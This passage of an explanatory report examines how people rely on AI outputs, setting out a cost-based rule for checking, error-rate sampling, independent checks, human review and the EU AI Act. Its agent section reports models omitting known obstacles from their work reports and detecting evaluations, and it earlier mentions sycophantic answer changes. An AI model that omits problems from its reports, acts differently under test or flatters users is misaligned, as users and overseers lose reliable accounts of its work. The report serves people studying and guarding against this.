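| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% | 121% |

All three measures made people more likely to resist wrong advice, but highlighting and hidden answers also seem to have made them less likely to accept right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' overall score for appropriate reliance, and none of the three did so on the jars. When the researchers counted people as relying if they moved more than halfway towards the advice, the total was exactly 100% for hidden answers and 119% for plain advice.

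Highlighting may have done poorly because it marks improbable words, which don't necessarily belong to doubtful claims. It also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Hidden answers took people longer to use, and some people may have ignored the advice because they didn't want to do the calculation.

The disclaimer's success is harder to explain, because it was identical on every answer and so didn't indicate which advice was wrong. It may have led people to read all of the advice more carefully. The result may also be partly due to chance, because it rests on two questions and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

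Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies they reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, people were better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task.

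### Confidence labels and source labels

People don't agree on what a confidence label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed designs with labels such as "85%" to eight chatbot users. Some took the figure to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

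In one experiment, 5,151 people each judged one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels and source labels had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever label they saw. The experiment measured first impressions, so it is weak evidence of how labels would affect decisions after weeks of use.

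A button that lets people check an answer may lower trust in false answers more than a warning icon does. Liao and Sundar gave some users of a health chatbot that produced false answers a warning icon, and others a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

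### Making users think first

Another approach is to slow people down. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested forced pauses in a study where participants rated their trust in a simulated assistant after each decision. Pauses when trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses when trust was low did not reduce underreliance. A pause gives people time to notice a problem with the advice, but no new reason to accept advice they distrust.

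Explanations worked better when the software matched them to the user's level of trust, giving reasons for the assistant's advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The method corrects for swings in trust but does not identify wrong answers. It would also be awkward to build into a product, because the researchers could not reliably estimate people's trust from their behaviour and had to keep asking them.

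In these experiments, as in those of Bo and colleagues, all participants gave an answer before seeing the advice. Answering first may have made them think harder, so the results may understate how much people rely on a chatbot when they ask it straight away. Users can also write down a tentative answer first, and then ask the model for the best case against the model's answer. That case is useful if it contains something they can check. The experiments on sycophancy showed that a model may abandon a right answer under mild pressure, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

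### What users question in real conversations

Laboratory participants know that researchers are studying their decisions. Biswas and Lin instead studied how users replied to answers in conversations that the users had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model sorted the replies into three groups: those that asked for support or confirmation ("What is your source?"), those that disputed the answer, and those that carried on without questioning it. The first two groups together made up 28.7% of the replies.

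The 28.7% doesn't measure how often people checked answers successfully. A person who looked up the answer elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it, and a person who wrongly disputed a right answer would count as questioning it. The records also don't show which answers were right, so we can't tell whether the answers people questioned were wrong.

The results suggest that an answer's wording has little influence on whether people question it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to accepting it, and about 4% more likely to dispute it. A statistical model that used only features of the answer predicted the user's reaction barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59. Visible reasoning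 was associated with more disputes in one collection of conversations and more requests for support in the other.

Differences between people and situations seem to matter more. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some people likewise checked regardless of the answer, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Whether they checked depended mainly on views they already held, such as their trust in chatbots. People who always or never check aren't using the features of the answer to decide, so an informative signal would make little difference to them.

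### Signals ranked by evidence

The ranking below starts with the signals that have best separated right answers from wrong ones. Links rank above matched wording because participants used real links, while the evidence for matched wording comes from a simulation. Contradictions give users a strong reason to doubt an answer, but they rank third because the evidence comes from only three answers.

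| Signal | Effect on users | Can a user apply it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The content of a linked source | Better discrimination, mostly among people who open the link | Yes, if the link works and the page deals with the claim |
| 2. Wording that matches the model's confidence | Better discrimination in a simulation | No, the developer has to provide it. Asking the same question again in new conversations is a rough substitute |
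| 3. A contradiction within the answer | Less acceptance of wrong answers | Yes, but most wrong answers don't contain one |
| 4. A pause, or reasons against the answer | Less overreliance when trust is high | Yes, by answering first and then asking for the opposing case |
| 5. A hedge or disclaimer unrelated to accuracy | Sometimes more care, sometimes just less reliance | Only as a reminder to look elsewhere |
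| 6. An explanation or written reasoning | Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike | Only by checking the individual steps |
| 7. Length, warmth or an appeal to unnamed experts | Length and warmth raise confidence or agreement without better discrimination. Appeals to experts seldom come with a source | No, the user should disregard them |

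## When should a user check an output, and what does checking achieve?

Most of the useful signals in that ranking give a user a reason to look further, which takes time. Checking every output would remove much of the benefit of having the system, but without any checks a user would accept all of its mistakes. A check is worth making when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes.

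### The checking rule

Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, an error that slips through costs *L*, and a check costs *c*. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. If the check finds every error and corrections are free, checking always costs *c*. The user should therefore accept without checking when

*p* × *L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* < *c* ÷ *L*.

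If an error costs £500 and a check costs £10, the threshold for checking is an error rate of 10/500, or 2%. Accepting an output unchecked costs £5 on average at an error rate of 1%, which is less than the check, and £25 at 5%, which is more. The same calculation works in minutes, as long as both quantities are in minutes.

By the same rule, checking is a waste when it costs more than the errors it prevents. For example, someone who spends 2,000 to check 200 outputs with an error rate of 0.5% prevents, on average, one error that would have cost 500.

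The harm an error does depends on how the user uses the output. A wrong date may do no harm in a first draft but a great deal in a contract. Reuse also increases the harm. If a mistake in a spreadsheet formula costs 5 per invoice and the formula will process 1,000 invoices, the mistake costs 5,000 in total. One check still costs 10, so the threshold for checking falls to a 0.2% chance of a mistake.

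Real checks miss some errors, and putting an error right takes work. If a check finds a share *s* of errors, and correcting each one costs *k*, then checking is worthwhile when

*p* > *c* ÷ [*s* × (*L* − *k*)].

If a check finds 60% of errors and correcting an error costs 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 10/(0.6 × 450), or 3.7%. A weaker check is worth making less often because it prevents less harm at the same cost. If a check also raises false alarms, the time they waste is part of its cost.

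There is a third option, which is to do the task without the system. Suppose that costs 50, including the harm from the user's own mistakes, and that this is also what the user does after finding an error. The average costs are then:

| Chance that the output is wrong | Accept unchecked | Check | Do the task without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 12 | 50 |
| 5% | 25 | 22 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 56 | 50 |

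Checking is the best option only when the system's error rate is between about 4% and 17%. Above that range, users miss so many errors when checking that they do better without the system.

The probability in the rule applies to the individual output, so a good confidence signal can save a lot of checking. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a signal marks 20 as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 errors. With the original costs and a perfect check, accepting everything costs 2,500 and checking everything costs 1,000. Checking only the 20 doubtful outputs costs 700, including 500 for the one error that gets through.

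An output with many claims is more likely to contain an error somewhere, but the relevant probability is that of an error in the claims the user's decision depends on.

### Estimating an error rate from a sample

A user with a recurring task can estimate the system's error rate by carefully checking a random sample of its past outputs and counting the errors. Published error rates rarely match the user's own task closely enough to use in the rule.

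Even a sample without errors leaves considerable doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 60 outputs, this chance is about 4.6% if the rate is 5%, and 30% if the rate is 2%. Finding no errors in 60 outputs is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 5%, but not against a rate of 2%. If *n* outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below the 2% threshold takes about 150 outputs without an error. A single error in 60 outputs suggests a rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 7.7% at the same confidence level.

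The checking rule uses average costs, so it needs a best guess of the error rate rather than the upper limit. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 60 outputs with no errors is (0 + 1)/(60 + 2), or 1.6%. That is just low enough for the user to stop checking every output. Someone about to apply the same decision to thousands of outputs should give the upper limit more weight, because a wrong estimate would do a lot of harm and checking a larger sample would take little effort by comparison.

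The sample has to be random. A sample of outputs that looked suspicious will overstate the error rate, and a sample of easy cases from the first week will understate it. The check also has to be good at finding errors. If it finds only 60% of them, the true error rate could still be about 8% even when the check finds no errors in 60 outputs.

An estimate of this kind goes out of date when the task changes, which is a form of distribution shift, or when the model changes. Providers often replace a model without any action by the user. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company during a period when three new Claude models came out, between September 2025 and February 2026. An error rate that a developer there measured in September might have described a superseded model by December.

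A user can keep the sampled questions and their verified answers, and rerun the questions whenever the model version changes. This quickly shows whether the new version fails on old cases, but not how it will do on new kinds of work. Checking a small random share of outputs indefinitely can reveal problems with both new versions and new kinds of work, but slowly. If the error rate jumps to 10% and the user checks one output in 20, the first detected error will come after 200 outputs on average, by which time about 19 others will have gone undetected.

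### Independent checks

The value of a check depends mostly on how often it passes a wrong output. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and checks A and B each pass 95% of the right ones. If A passes 10% of the wrong outputs, 1.2% of the outputs it passes are wrong. If B passes 60% of the wrong outputs, 6.6% of the outputs it passes are wrong. A user who accepts an error rate of at most 2% can stop after check A but not after check B.

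A check is likely to pass a wrong output if it has the same weakness that produced the error. The common checks run roughly from the most independent to the least:

| Check | How it can miss the model's error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement differs from the claim the user cares about | High until someone has put the claim into formal language, then very low |
| Running the code | The tests leave out the faulty case | Low once tests exist |
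| Opening the cited source | The source is wrong, or a model wrote it | Usually minutes |
| Second person | The person lacks the expertise or defers to the model | Minutes or hours of skilled work |
| Another model | It learned from similar text | Seconds |
| Same model again | It has the same gaps and misconceptions | Seconds |

Even the strongest checks can fail to be independent of the output they check. Suppose a shop accepts returns up to and including the 30th day, and a model writes code that rejects them on day 30. If the same model also writes the tests, they may contain the same error, and the code will pass. Someone who knows the policy should write that test, or at least read it. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to confirm that the definitions mean what they should.

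A second person's check is more independent if they form a view before seeing the model's answer. It may also be the first check people drop. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software practitioners. Some said they turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, though they still verified its output. They may have been giving up two of their more independent sources, but the survey was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common this habit is.

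Asking the same model again can expose a random error, as the work on repeated samples showed, but it is a poor way to catch an error the model makes consistently. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal case from 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it. The decision did not exist, and the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

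Checking with a different model is more independent than asking the same model again, but a different model can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key or from unusually plausible wrong options, but plausible wrong answers can also mislead both models in ordinary use.

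If two models are each right on 90 of 100 four-option questions and their errors are independent, they would agree on the right answer 81 times and on the same wrong answer about 0.3 times, so only 0.4% of their shared answers would be wrong. But if the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they would agree on 85 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Then 3.4% of their shared answers would be wrong, which is about two thirds lower than each model's 10% error rate but still above the 2% threshold.

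How much models' errors overlap varies with the task. In the study of generated code described earlier, other models usually did not repeat one model's error, perhaps because a program can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Disagreement between models is a useful warning for both kinds of task, and it takes almost no effort to find.

### Does human review work?

Many organisations rely on a person to approve each output, but this prevents an error only if several steps succeed. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that a response may need checking), verification and reliance, and they divide verification into attempts and successes. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only the final decision, so it is often unclear which step failed. User satisfaction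 can't replace these measures. In one experiment on choosing cars, people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of older evidence, covering 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the system. The combination beat both when people were better than the system, but adding a person lowered performance when the system was better.

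The second comparison is demanding because it assumes that someone knows in advance whether the person or the system is better at the task. It matches the baseline in Guo and colleagues' framework, which is the score from always following the system or never following it. People who score below that baseline overrode the system in the wrong cases. Most of the experiments were done before chatbots were widely used, so the averages are weak evidence about current ones.

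More recent trials have given doctors faulty advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on each by about 28 points.

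The doctors' expertise and training therefore did not fully protect them. But no group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Patients face a different problem, which is that they may do worse with a model than the model does alone. In a study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and a language model to consult. The models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. Part of the failure came from the conversation between user and model, so even if these users had known the model's true error rate, they could have inferred little from it about how well they would do with the model.

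An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the outputs they check. Airport security does this by projecting fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *s*, the share of errors they catch in the checking rule, is 60%, although the true share could be from about 36% to 81%. Planted errors also let reviewers find out whether they were right, which ordinary work seldom does.

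### When output grows faster than review

A reviewer who would catch most errors in ten outputs may catch far fewer in twenty if the time available stays the same. An example is the company that He and colleagues studied, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

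| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Typical size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. By these figures, roughly nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

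The results don't establish that this is overreliance. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Under the checking rule, reviewing less is sensible if the extra changes rarely contain serious errors. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that their measures are coarse and miss defects and hard-to-maintain code, so quality may still have suffered. Reviewers may also have read some changes carefully before approving them without comment.

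*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review became less common as signs of automation increased. Changes with traces of AI got a human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors probably account for it.

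Automated review can find errors with little effort, but a language model that reviews code written by another language model may share its blind spots. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) does not support the idea that AI review relieves people of the volume of work, although heavy workloads may be why some teams adopted it. One developer in the study used AI comments sensibly, by going to the line of code that a comment referred to and forming an independent view of it.

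A user who doesn't have time to check everything should rank the outputs by *p* × *s* × (*L* − *k*) ÷ *c*, the harm prevented per unit of checking cost, and check the highest first. Suppose two checks cost the same and are equally likely to find an error, and correction costs are negligible. A change to payment software with a 2% chance of an error costing 5,000 has an expected loss of 100. An internal report with a 10% chance of an error costing 200 has an expected loss of 20. The user should check the payment software change first, although the report is five times as likely to be wrong.

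### Fabricated citations in court

Under this rule, lawyers should clearly check the citations a language model gives them. Looking up a cited decision takes perhaps five minutes, which might cost $25. If a fabricated citation leads to a $5,000 fine, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fabrication exceeds 0.5%, even before counting the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation. The lawyer should also check that the decision supports the claim and that no higher court has overturned it.

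Many people don't check outputs. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. By spring 2026 it had more than 1,000 entries, involving both lawyers and people who represented themselves. People kept making this mistake long after the first cases became widely known. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or how many fabrications courts missed.

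According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts have treated these citations as a professional's failure to verify, not as a tool's excusable mistake. An organisation may also be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though another page had the correct information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known to trust one part of the website over another.

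The two kinds of case are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever can check most easily. A lawyer can look up a decision in minutes, and an airline knows its own refund policy, but a passenger would have to find a contradiction they have no reason to suspect.

### When the user sees only an agent's report

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs or search the web. After hours of work, it typically returns a short report. The user may then judge the work from this report without seeing the work itself. Because the same model wrote the report, this check is about as independent as asking the model whether its answer is right.

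Two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, illustrate the problem. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's announcement specifies that this happened in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

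An omission is harder to find than a false statement because the output contains no statement about the omitted item to check. Suppose a user asks an agent to combine twelve monthly sales files, but the March file is missing. The agent estimates March from the other months and reports only that it has produced the annual total. The user could discover the problem by counting the files in the folder, but not by rereading the agent's report.

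The user should check what the agent did or produced, for example by looking at the changed files, the record of commands or the output of a test. It also helps to ask in advance for a list of anything the agent could not find, do or confirm. According to OpenAI, added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce omissions. The list is still the model's own account, so even if it looks complete, it is weaker evidence than a count of the files.

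Test results may also understate how often an agent leaves things out. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. So a sample of the agent's real work is better evidence than a test.

The timing of a check matters more when a model acts as an agent than when it only gives answers. A user can read a drafted email before sending it, but an agent with access to the account may send it before the user has read it. Checking after an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, is too late to prevent it, so the user should require approval beforehand. In long tasks, it also helps to check early results that later steps depend on. If the agent misreads the sales data in its second step, a check at that point lets the user correct the mistake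 before the agent builds on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. A general chatbot used for everyday questions is not usually in this category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and migration. The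 second confirmation is an independent check, provided that the second person doesn't simply defer to the first.

Awareness of automation bias alone is a modest safeguard. General warnings had weak and mixed effects in the experiments described earlier, and the doctors in Pakistan followed some of the faulty advice despite their training. To know whether its oversight is effective, as Article 14 requires, an organisation needs evidence that reviewers catch errors, though the article does not set a minimum share that they must catch.

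Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use, along with the relevant metrics. The user can take the declared figure as a starting value for *p*, but it has the same limits as any published error rate, so checking a local sample is still useful.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.
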